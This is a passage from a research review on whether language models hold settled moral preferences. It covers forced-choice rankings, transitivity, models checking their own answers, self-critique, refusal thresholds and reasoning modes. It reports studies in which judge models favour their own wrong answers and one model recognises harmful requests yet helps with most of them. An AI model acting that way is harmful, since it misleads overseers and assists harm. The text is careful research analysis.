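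Leaving out neutral answers can cause both the rise and the fall. The stated part compares each value with 15 others. Suppose a model has a firm priority in five of a value's comparisons and none in the other ten. Under forced choice, those ten produce wins and losses more or less at random. A value that wins all five firm comparisons will average 10 wins out of 15, and a value that wins four will average 9. Chance in the other ten typically moves each total by one or two wins, which is enough to swap the two values. If the model can answer "it depends" in those ten, the win rates become 100% and 80%, which puts the values in the right order. This cleaner ranking can then match the revealed one, which still rests on 3,000 forced choices.

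Leaving out neutral answers can remove almost all of a model's answers to the dilemmas. A model that is neutral in 98% of them leaves only 60 choices from which to rank 16 values. Chance will largely determine such a ranking, so its correlation with any other ranking will tend towards zero and be negative for some models. The dilemmas in which the model does choose may also be unusual. If it chooses only when one action is plainly unacceptable, its choices are weak evidence of how it ranks values in general. The low correlations therefore do not show that the models violated their stated values.

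The rise to 0.7 may have a second cause. Mahajan and colleagues appear to have kept the original LitmusValues questions for the forced version, which use wording such as "In practice, do you act in favor of" one value or the other. Their own version asks which value should take priority when the two conflict. Since dilemmas are conflicts, answers to the new wording might predict the models' choices better even without the neutral options. A cleaner test would force a choice with the new wording, then drop the pairs on which the model was neutral when it had four options.

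They also put each model's stated ranking of values in its system prompt and told the model always to follow the higher-ranked value. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved Claude models' choices further away. If the rankings had summarised priorities that the models already applied, following them should have been easy. But a strict ranking is a poor guide to action, because it requires favouring the top value even when little is at stake for that value and much is at stake for the others.

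A neutral answer about two abstract values is often correct. A person who knew what to do in every case could still decline to say whether privacy or truthfulness matters more in general. The range from 48.2% to 100% therefore does not estimate how many moral verdicts are unsettled. Neutral answers to the dilemmas are better evidence, because each dilemma gives the model the details of a case. Models differed greatly in how often they gave such answers. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly chose an action, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models almost never did.

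### Do the choices fit a ranking?

A model with settled priorities should make transitive choices. That is, if it judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should judge cruelty worse than disrespect. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tests for transitivity in five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all run without reasoning.

Each question described two wrongs and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, loyalty or sanctity, which can be paired in 21 ways. Every model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices in total. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

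In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking, whereas only about one set in 400 would fit if a coin toss decided every pair. But the models rarely applied a ranking firmly. Only eight sets had a probability of at least 90% for the higher-ranked wrong in every pair.

Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may be slight, since a ranking of seven counts as changed even if only two neighbours trade places. Others were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst in the original order and second least bad in the reverse order.

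A model that chooses by position can appear to rank moral wrongs. If physical harm is always listed before disloyalty, and disloyalty before disrespect, a model that always picks the first option will seem to rank the three with perfect consistency. A ranking is much better evidence of a preference if it stays the same when the order of the options is reversed.

When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models seemed to have almost the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. The researchers call the average ranking an artifact, which may be too strong, because averaging over the two orders is a reasonable way to cancel a habit of favoring one position, and it can reveal a weak tendency. But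 people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty at every level, so the models' agreement on the worst and least bad wrongs may reflect the examples more than the principles. Either way, an average ranking is a poor guide to how one of these models will answer in a particular case.

Inconsistent choices might also come from several settled rankings inside one model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue for this explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven open models which of two people a runaway car should kill, using 50 characters from the Moral Machine. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. The estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6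 for people.

The transitivity test gives this idea much less support, since only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. But the test is strict. Suppose a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but judges A worse than C only half the time. No mixture can produce this pattern, because every ranking that puts A as worse than B and B as worse than C also puts A as worse than C. The statistical model of Chawla and colleagues fits such cases better because it allows for some random answers.

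The same method also found more than four rankings in two models asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a question with one right answer. Several apparent rankings can therefore reflect ignorance, so the rankings found in the moral dilemmas do not necessarily represent several sets of values.

### Hard choices and contradictory advice

If a preference is unsettled, a model should be more likely to abstain when it can. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested four models from early 2025 on a scale with a neutral midpoint, in 60 runs. In one scenario, the model headed a company that could afford to improve either workplace safety or environmental protection, but not both. Hubbard and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because both sides involve values that people treat as sacred. In a routine trade-off, such as a higher salary against a shorter commute, neither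 side involves such values.

The models rated the two kinds of choice about equally difficult (4.69 for tragic, 4.93 for routine), but they chose the midpoint in 52% of routine trade-offs and 10% of tragic ones. In 87% of the tragic ones, they chose the first option, which was either safety at work or flood prevention. People tend to split about evenly on such choices. Hubbard and colleagues compare the models' reports of difficulty to crocodile tears and suggest that the same mismatch in a human would be a sign of duplicity.

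But a judge can find a case hard and still reach the same verdict every time. The models could abstain and mostly did not, which is some evidence against the view that these preferences are unsettled. The evidence is weaker because the study did not report swapping the order of the options. Across 180 decisions, the models chose the first option 138 times and the second five times. In 60 of those decisions, the first option protected a sacred value against an ordinary one, so it was the obvious choice. In the other 120, a preference for whichever option came first could explain some of the decisiveness.

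Contradictions in free text would be more direct evidence. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradiction rates of up to 78% within a single ethical framework. They gave three small models four scenarios, each with three prompts in the style of each framework: deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They then translated the replies into formal logic and compared them in pairs.

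The 78% figure is seven of nine pairs, all from one scenario in the deontological style. Across all frameworks and scenarios, the tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even some of those conflicts are doubtful. The scenario behind the 78% is about lying to a mother with dementia, who keeps forgetting that her husband is dead. One prompt describes the lie as a violation of a universal duty, and another describes telling the truth as a failure to protect her. Both include the question "Is this morally correct?", so the question is about opposite acts. Llama 3.1 8B replied to the first that the answer depended on motives and consequences, and to the second that it depended on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these replies as failing to align, but a person could easily accept both, so they are better evidence that a small model hedges than that it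 contradicts itself.

### Is "it depends" an evasion?

Models may also hedge because developers trained them to avoid taking sides, in which case "it depends" could hide a preference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on 84% of Gu and colleagues' general questions, although they had told it to choose, but it did choose in their concrete scenarios. They suspect that the neutrality reflects a "shallow alignment strategy" for avoiding criticism, but they did not test this. One would equally expect this pattern from a model that needs the details of a case before it can decide.

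Models can also choose a neutral option for reasons unrelated to the question, and the share of neutral answers depends partly on which options the prompt offers. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave models lists of somebody's preferences and asked questions that sometimes could not be answered from the lists. When the prompt offered no way to say that a question was unanswerable, models often answered anyway. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise such questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose it even when the answer followed from the list.

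Two further measurements could distinguish evasion from an unsettled preference. A researcher can force the choice many times, with the options in both orders and the question worded in several ways, and can then make one option slightly better.

| What lies behind "it depends" | Repeated forced choices | After a slight improvement to one option |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden preference | Favour the same option | Usually still favour that option |
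| An exact tie | Favour neither steadily | Favour the improved option |
| An unsettled preference | Favour neither steadily | May still favour neither |

The improvement has to be small but unmistakable, which is hard to achieve. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. Most of the outcomes concerned politics, the economy or personal finances. When models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared the versions with a fixed alternative, the better versions did at least as well as the worse ones at every step in only 59.5% of cases.

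The models usually chose decisively even when their choices were inconsistent, so a firm answer does not guarantee a settled preference. However, the measure is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure, and the choices mostly moved in the right direction overall. Each improvement also changes the wording, which may itself affect the answer.

Calibrating these tests on preferences the researcher already knows would help. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) has a suitable design, in which the prompt describes a user who is indifferent between, for example, vivid and muted finishes. The model then reports the user's preference, makes a forced choice, or chooses from a menu that includes indifference. If it reports the indifference correctly but consistently favours one finish when forced to choose, that consistency cannot come from the user's preference.

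Pradhan and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B almost identical as policy advisers, but only Muse usually took a strong position when forced to choose. Repeated forced choices are therefore useful because they can reveal a consistent leaning that neutral advice doesn't show, as was often the case with Muse. Claude's neutral advice may reflect unsettled preferences, although training could also have taught it to stay balanced when forced to choose.

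## Whether a model approves of its own moral answers

A researcher can show a model a verdict it has just given and ask whether the verdict is right. If the model has a settled view that the man making tea did nothing wrong, it should accept that verdict. If it had no settled view and merely produced one of two possible verdicts, it may well reject it. Checking is an imperfect test of whether the model has a settled view, because it is also a task format, and a model can accept or reject a verdict for reasons unrelated to the case.

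### Answering a question and checking the answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model accepts its own answers. Researchers ask the model a question (the generator prompt), then show it its answer and ask whether that answer is correct (the validator prompt).

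A model that approves of everything would score 100% on this simple version, so Li and colleagues changed the test in two ways. For some tasks, they asked the model for a wrong answer half the time, which it then had to reject to count as consistent. For others, they put the model's answer next to an alternative, in random order, and asked it which was better. A model that always said yes, or always picked the first option, would score about 50%.

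GPT-4 scored 76% and the open model Alpaca-30B scored 60%. GPT-4's scores ranged from 95% on factual questions to 52% on a task where it had to write in keeping with a persona's beliefs despite a conflicting request. Both models are long out of date, and none of the six tasks involved a moral dilemma.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts from fields such as medicine and finance. Each model produced something with a required property, then judged whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged 0.91 when models listed attributes that a concept lacks. It averaged −0.08 when they gave a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then assessed that reasoning. In another test, a Gemini 2.5 model offered the six-yard line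 on a soccer pitch as an example of something with several listed attributes, then denied that it had all of them. Repeated runs matched the usual outcome 92% of the time, so noise explains only a small part of these failures.

A model can also be consistently wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes that clinicians had identified, even after allowing for medical exam scores. However, they compared only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. They also could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. Still, a model with a firm but mistaken moral view will give the wrong verdict and then approve of it.

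### Four kinds of check

A model can check several different things about the quarrel over the tea:

- Its own answer: "You concluded that neither of them was at fault. Is that right?"
- Another's answer: "A reader concluded that the man was at fault. Is that right?"
- Two answers: "Which of these replies to the man is better?"
- A request, before answering it: "He wants help writing a message that calls her oversensitive. Would it be wrong to help?"

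Even a model with a firm stance can respond differently when it checks than when it answers. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives one reason: when answering, a model has to divide its probability among all the valid answers, but when checking, it can give each of them a confident yes. If five replies to the man were equally good, a consistent model could write each one 20% of the time and accept all five. The 20% would not mean that it doubted any of them. This account assumes that every answer is either valid or invalid, which is often too simple for moral advice.

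The checker also sees the finished text, whereas the model writing the reply had to commit to its opening before the rest existed. The checker can therefore detect, for example, that a reply never mentions the girlfriend's anxiety. But a well-written argument may lead it to accept a verdict it would not have reached alone.

A model's threshold for approving a verdict can also differ from its threshold for giving one. It might accept "the girlfriend overreacted" as reasonable but never give that answer itself, or give cautious advice that it would not mark as correct. A model that tends to answer "no" will also reject more verdicts, while one that tends to agree with whatever it reads will accept more.

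The models that answer best are also not always the ones that check best. *UQ* (2025), which evaluates models on difficult and unsolved questions, reports that the gap between answering and checking widens as models become more capable, though the trend is noisy. OpenAI's o3 checked answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not answer better. A company therefore could not assume that the model that gives the best moral advice would also be the best at judging it.

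### Does a model favour its own answers?

A model that struggles to tell good answers from bad ones will approve of many weak answers, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own weak answer than a similarly weak answer from another model. Chae, Kim and colleagues cite an estimate in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) that about 90% of the self-preference in earlier measurements came from judges' uncertainty about difficult questions.

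Some self-preference remains in studies with stricter comparisons. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. A checker that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

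*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar pattern in written medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it, even when the names were hidden. Showing the names reduced the effect slightly.

Chae and colleagues found no preference for a model's own work once they had removed the models' writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then rated all the selections without being told which model had made them. Many models scored their own selections higher, but this preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

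Labels did affect the scores. Scores averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when the prompt called a selection "your own selection" and 4.5 when it attributed the selection to "another language model". The difference was almost the same whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. A researcher who begins a moral check with "You concluded" may therefore get more approval than one who begins with "A reader concluded", even when the verdict is the same.

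The medical results could arise without any bias towards the model's own work, because a model that misreads an X-ray when answering will probably misread it again when checking. Likewise, a model whose stance is that the man did nothing wrong should accept its own verdict more often than the verdict of a model that blames him. To find out whether a model favours its own moral answers because they are its own, a researcher has to compare them with other models' answers that reach the same verdict.

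### Self-critique of moral verdicts

There is little direct evidence on whether a model approves of its own moral verdicts. Most careful studies of checking concern arithmetic, medicine or other subjects, and research on moral self-critique mainly measures whether a second attempt is better, not whether the model approves of the first.

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model approves of its own moral answers. It compares ten ways of prompting GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on short moral cases and Reddit conflicts. Having the model answer, criticise its answer and then revise it scored 0.143 on the paper's measure of moral competence, compared with 0.847 for a direct answer.

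Thomas and colleagues rescaled each result so that the worst combination of model and method got 0 and the best got 1. The score of 0.143 therefore does not mean that the models were right 14% of the time. If the worst combination had been right 60% of the time and the best 96%, 0.143 would correspond to about 65%. They tested self-critique on only 50 to 100 of the short cases per model, but they compared methods on the same cases, and two of the shorter methods did significantly better than self-critique.

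In one case, the researchers changed "put shampoo in her coffee" to "put sugar in her coffee", which made the act acceptable, but a model using self-critique still answered incorrectly. Prompting the model to look for mistakes may have encouraged it to find fault with correct verdicts. Some of the drop could also come from the program that extracted the verdicts, because longer replies are harder to parse. Thomas and colleagues tested only one general-purpose version of self-critique and do not rule out that a better one would help.

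Other research is more favourable to self-correction. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that when they repeatedly told models to improve their replies, performance improved and then levelled off. They think the instructions activate moral concepts that make the model less uncertain. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined the internal activity of six models on four tasks related to morality. Self-correction instructions shifted this activity in a consistent direction, and adding that shift directly could change behaviour more than the instructions did.

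These findings suggest that asking a model to correct itself can work even if the model doesn't identify what was wrong with its first answer. The request may only push the second answer towards more moral language. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, similarly report that models can recognise immoral aspects of their output but struggle to find the cause when correcting it, and that the corrections rely on shortcuts based on how the training texts are phrased. Training a model to recognise and correct problems at the same time made the two skills inconsistent with each other. A revised verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model disapproved of the original, and a verdict that stays the same through several rounds of revision may only show that the instruction has stopped having an effect.

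### Condemning someone else's inference

A model could also condemn reasoning in others that it uses itself. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repeating an earlier experiment on people. They described a man and a woman who work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Each model estimated how likely the man was to be the pilot, then revised its estimate after being told that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. Both models initially rated the man as more likely than the woman to be the pilot.

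Later in the same conversation, the model read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that Person X had concluded that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated this conclusion from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on all four, and Claude's was 1. The people in the earlier experiment gave median ratings of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemn others for an inference they make themselves.

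The models' own estimates suggest a different explanation. In a separate task, the two people at the hospital were a doctor and a nurse. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who has operated is the doctor:

P(doctor | operated) = P(doctor) × d / (P(doctor) × d + P(nurse) × n)

Here d is the share of doctors who operate and n is the share of nurses who do. Suppose the man has a 70% chance of being the doctor before anyone mentions surgery, the woman has a 30% chance, and half of doctors and 5% of nurses operate. The probability of being the doctor then rises to 96% for the man if he operated and 81% for the woman if she did, so Person X's reasoning would be sound. But the models almost always estimated that no nurses operate (n = 0), which makes the probability 100% for both, whatever it was before.

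On those numbers, the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. In a pilot study, both models chose "equally likely" every time, so they could give Person X a low rating for accuracy without contradicting themselves. Some of their final estimates fell short of the 100% that their own numbers implied, but this is a much smaller inconsistency than hypocrisy.

This explanation fits other pilot studies less well. In those, both models also condemned Person X for the same inference about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. Many people who pour concrete are not construction workers, so the share of men in the trade is still relevant. But the pilots did not collect the models' own probability estimates, so they can't show that the models would have reasoned as Person X did. A more direct test would be to attribute a model's own estimate to Person X and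 have the model judge it.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

The gap between checking and answering can be large in safety tests. In *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B recognised 100% of a set of harmful requests but declined only 21%. The model may detect that a request is harmful and help anyway, or it may need stronger signs of harm to decline a request than to call it harmful.

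Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the threshold for reporting one of them. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and F the share of harmless requests that it declines by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

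A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A higher c means the model is less willing to decline any request. A model that declines 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 0. If it declines 60% and 1% instead, d′ is still 2.6, but c rises to 1.0. The model then helps with four times as many harmful requests, although it distinguishes them from harmless ones just as well.

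Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They kept the requests the same and changed the instructions in the system prompt. The average c was 0.55 when the instructions put answering first and 0.30 when they put refusing first, and c was lower in all 13 models when refusing came first. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed d′, which went from 2.36 to 2.41.

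This makes a difference in threshold a plausible but unproven explanation for gaps like Qwen's. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, not whether the model was judging or answering a request. They also used the models' refusals to infer how well the models distinguish between requests, and acknowledge that this does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm. They tested the three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

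The figures of 100% and 21% can't settle the question either, because they cover only harmful requests. A model that called every request harmful would also recognise 100% of the harmful ones. A researcher would need to test harmful and harmless requests in both roles to see whether d′ changes or only c does.

The same distinction applies to blame. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions to judge, their models' judgments of who behaved worse may have stayed the same while the threshold for blaming anyone rose. Calculating d′ requires cases with an agreed answer, so this method can help with clear wrongs but not with the quarrel over the tea.

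### Training a model on its own judgments

Developers who use a model's judgments to train it have to decide which role to trust. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues had a model write a reply, then criticise and revise it using a written list of principles. They then trained the original model on the revised replies. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies, and its preferences became the reward for further training. People wrote the principles but did not label individual replies as harmful.

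This method assumes that a model is better at criticizing answers than writing them, at least when it has a principle to apply. *Constitutional AI* provides some support for this, since revisions were more harmless when the model wrote a critique first than when it revised the reply directly, and models became much better at identifying harms as they became more capable. The assumption also fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that some models accept an option when they are the agent but reject it when they are an observer. But a critic will miss errors that it shares with the author, as *Verification Mirage* found in medicine.

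The poor results of self-critique in *ProMoral-Bench* do not necessarily conflict with this. A critic that looks too hard for harm may make a reply overly cautious, but the reply can still be useful. In a task that accepts only "acceptable" or "unacceptable", the same strictness can change a correct "acceptable" to "unacceptable".

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested the effect of training a model with its own judgments of moral arguments as the reward. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to confirm that, in each one, no course of action could satisfy both duties. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the point of view of a given ethical theory. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference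 changed with the order. Training rewarded the winning arguments.

The model was a reasonable judge of arguments before training. On pairs of arguments written by people, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time, counting only the pairs where it preferred the same argument in both orders. The researchers then tested its moral judgment on other material.

| | Before training | After training |
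|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice avoids a direct answer | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row uses the ambiguous dilemmas of Scherrer and colleagues. On the usual test, which changes the order of the options, the model had become much more consistent. It also wrote more firmly, using "must" and "should" more often. But when given both sides of the same conflict, it still supported both narrators almost as often as before, and it was more likely to accept a user's assumptions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to build on the nearest available premise, usually the one in the prompt.

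The experiment used one small model, trained once in each version, so larger models could respond differently. Two variations of the training also made the verdicts steadier without improving moral judgment. No version used a separate model as the judge, so it is unclear whether the result comes from self-judgment or from rewarding good arguments in general.

Training also affected the two roles differently. The model used the same weights for both, but training rewarded only its answers. As an answerer, it changed its verdict about half as often as before when the options swapped places. As a judge of paired arguments written by people, it changed its preference more often after a swap, in 38.5% of pairs compared with 29.9% before training. When it preferred the same argument in both orders, its choices matched people's as well as they had before.

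## Whether reasoning before answering removes the differences

Many of these differences come from experiments in which a model had to answer at once. Most leading models can now write out their reasoning before they answer. The views in the earlier sections predict different effects from this. If answer habits distort a stable judgment, reasoning should reduce the distortion, because the model can reach a verdict before it has to pick a word or a letter. If models act against their own judgment, thinking about what is right should bring their actions closer to it. If the task shapes the verdict, much of the dependence on the task should remain, because the model still reasons about one particular form of the question. And if a preference is unsettled, a model may reach a firm answer on one attempt and the opposite answer on the next.

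### How much the models reason

Turning on a reasoning setting does not guarantee that a model reasons. At the low setting in Huang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 96.5% and GPT-5.6-Luna on 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. A comparison of Sonnet 5 at "none" and "low" would therefore be almost entirely between immediate answers.

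*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* switched reasoning on and off in five models without changing their weights. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call, about a sentence or two, and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Qwen3.5 changed its verdict on 9% of the 100 scenarios, DeepSeek-V3.1 on 8%, GPT-5.5 on 6%, and Claude and Gemini 3 Flash on 1% each. Because Claude reasoned so briefly, its result is weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning. But Gemini used an average of 532 tokens and changed its verdict just as rarely, so the amount of reasoning does not fully explain the differences between models.

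The models also agreed with one another about as much with reasoning as without it. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that works like kappa but allows more than two judges, was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, a total gain of about 27 pairs. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because scenarios selected for disagreement tend to show less of it on a second test. The other 79 scenarios had been unanimous, so their agreement could only fall. Four of them gained a dissenter, which removed 16 agreeing pairs. The net gain was therefore about 11 pairs out of roughly 1,000.

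Reasoning changed the ethical theory that a model named as its basis, such as utilitarianism or deontology, on 9% to 19% of scenarios. The paper concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. However, the models chose from six labels for the theory and only two verdicts, so the labels had more room to change. The labels also varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios when the same call was repeated, so much of the relabelling may be noise.

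All of these answers used the same format, so the experiment shows how often reasoning changes a verdict, but not whether reasoning makes different formats agree.

### Which answer habits survive

Huang's results partly confirm that reasoning weakens answer habits. In models that reasoned at length, the lean towards "yes" or "no" (b, which runs from −1 to +1) shrank by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. Haiku's lean had been −0.74, so more than half of it remained.

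Reasoning can reduce one preference without clearly changing another. Sonnet 4.6 almost lost its preference for the last option at its highest reasoning setting, where it typically used 656 reasoning tokens. That preference went from −0.13 to −0.02, but its preference between the words "yes" and "no" did not clearly change. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no preference between "yes" and "no" without reasoning (+0.01), but it leaned towards "yes" at the next setting (+0.19) and somewhat less at the one after that (+0.11).

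As GPT-5.6-Luna's reasoning setting rose, its hidden bias towards affirming, which appeared when letters stood for yes and no, fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22. The usual test of reversing the question would have missed this improvement, because the model's b hardly changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09).

A habit can also seem to disappear because the model has become more decisive. Suppose that, in Huang's formula, the habit m stays at 0.2 while reasoning makes the switch near a tie sharper, lowering s from 0.1 to 0.03. In a dilemma where the model's stance θ is 0.3, b falls from 0.26 to 0.03. In a closer dilemma, where θ is 0.1, b rises from 0.68 to 0.97. The habit now affects a narrower range of cases, but it almost completely determines the answer within that range.

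This could be true of Claude Opus 5. At maximum reasoning, all its measured habits were small, but its fitted s was only 0.03, and Huang could not tell whether the habits had weakened or the dilemmas were no longer close enough to a tie to reveal them. The model's stance, estimated from ratings on a scale from −1 to +1, differed by only about 0.06 with and without reasoning. We would expect such a small difference if the model had a stable judgment and its habits had distorted its answers.

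### Verdicts that still depend on the presentation

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) on the 1,200 texts from their format experiment. These models changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ. They compare this with the 22% to 28% of verdicts that changed between structured formats in their ordinary models, and conclude that reasoning does not remove the dependence on format.

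That comparison may understate how much reasoning helps. The 22% to 28% comes from the 100 original posts. On the full set of 1,200 texts, the ordinary models gave different verdicts in different structured formats about 32% of the time, and compared with that figure the reasoning models would look considerably steadier. It is also unclear what the 19.4% measures. With four models and 1,200 texts, it would mean more than 900 changed verdicts for even one change of format, but an appendix lists only 168 for the reasoning models. The result is evidence that verdicts still depend somewhat on format when models reason first, but not that reasoning fails to reduce that dependence.

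More capable models are similarly sensitive to how a dilemma is presented, even with reasoning on. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations with four reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In each conversation, a user described a dilemma, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. Swapping the order of the reasons changed the model's judgment in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Putting the reasons in separate messages instead of one changed it in 10% to 24%. The models did, however, ignore irrelevant remarks about the weather.

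Some of these changes may be noise, because Tennant and colleagues could not afford to run each conversation more than once. They set the temperature to 0, but replies can vary even then. They also did not test the models without reasoning, and the judgments might have changed even more often if the models had answered immediately.

### Why re-checking goes with instability

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked for signs of careful thought in the three models whose reasoning is visible. They had another model label 9,831 pieces of reasoning according to whether they included re-checking a conclusion, for instance by comparing it with the facts or considering another interpretation. About 46% did. When a model re-checked its conclusion on a text in all three formats, its verdicts agreed across the formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never re-checked.

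Hard cases could cause both the re-checking and the changes of verdict, so this pattern does not show that re-checking makes a model less consistent. Suppose half the cases are easy, with verdicts that agree across formats 80% of the time, and half are hard, with 35% agreement. Suppose also that re-checking has no effect on verdicts, but the model re-checks 10% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones. Agreement would then be 39.5% among the re-checked cases and 75.5% among the others, almost exactly the observed pattern.

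The data support this explanation. When one model re-checked its answer on a text, the others also did so 85.2% of the time, which suggests that something about the text prompted it. Agreement between the models was 24.6% on the texts with the most re-checking and 81.7% on those with the least.

The difficulty of the cases less easily explains the result for QwQ, which was given the same texts as the other models but re-checked most often (63%) and was the least stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe it as going back and forth with phrases such as "but wait" without settling on a conclusion. But QwQ is only one model, and it differs from the others in many ways. To test whether re-checking itself affects stability, an experiment would have to make the same model re-check some of its answers, chosen at random, and stop it from re-checking others.

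### Reasons before and after the choice

Asking a model to reason also changes the task, so it can change the verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas like the Moral Machine's, about which of two groups a driverless car should save. The models reasoned before choosing in one version and explained their choice afterwards in the other. Another model sorted their reasons into 16 types, some based on outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and others on duties, such as protecting the vulnerable.

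The researchers scored the balance of the models' reasons from −1 (all about duties) to +1 (all about outcomes). The average was 0.05 when the models reasoned before choosing and 0.23 when they explained their choice afterwards. The reasoning before the choice was therefore close to an even mixture, but more duty-based than the later explanations.

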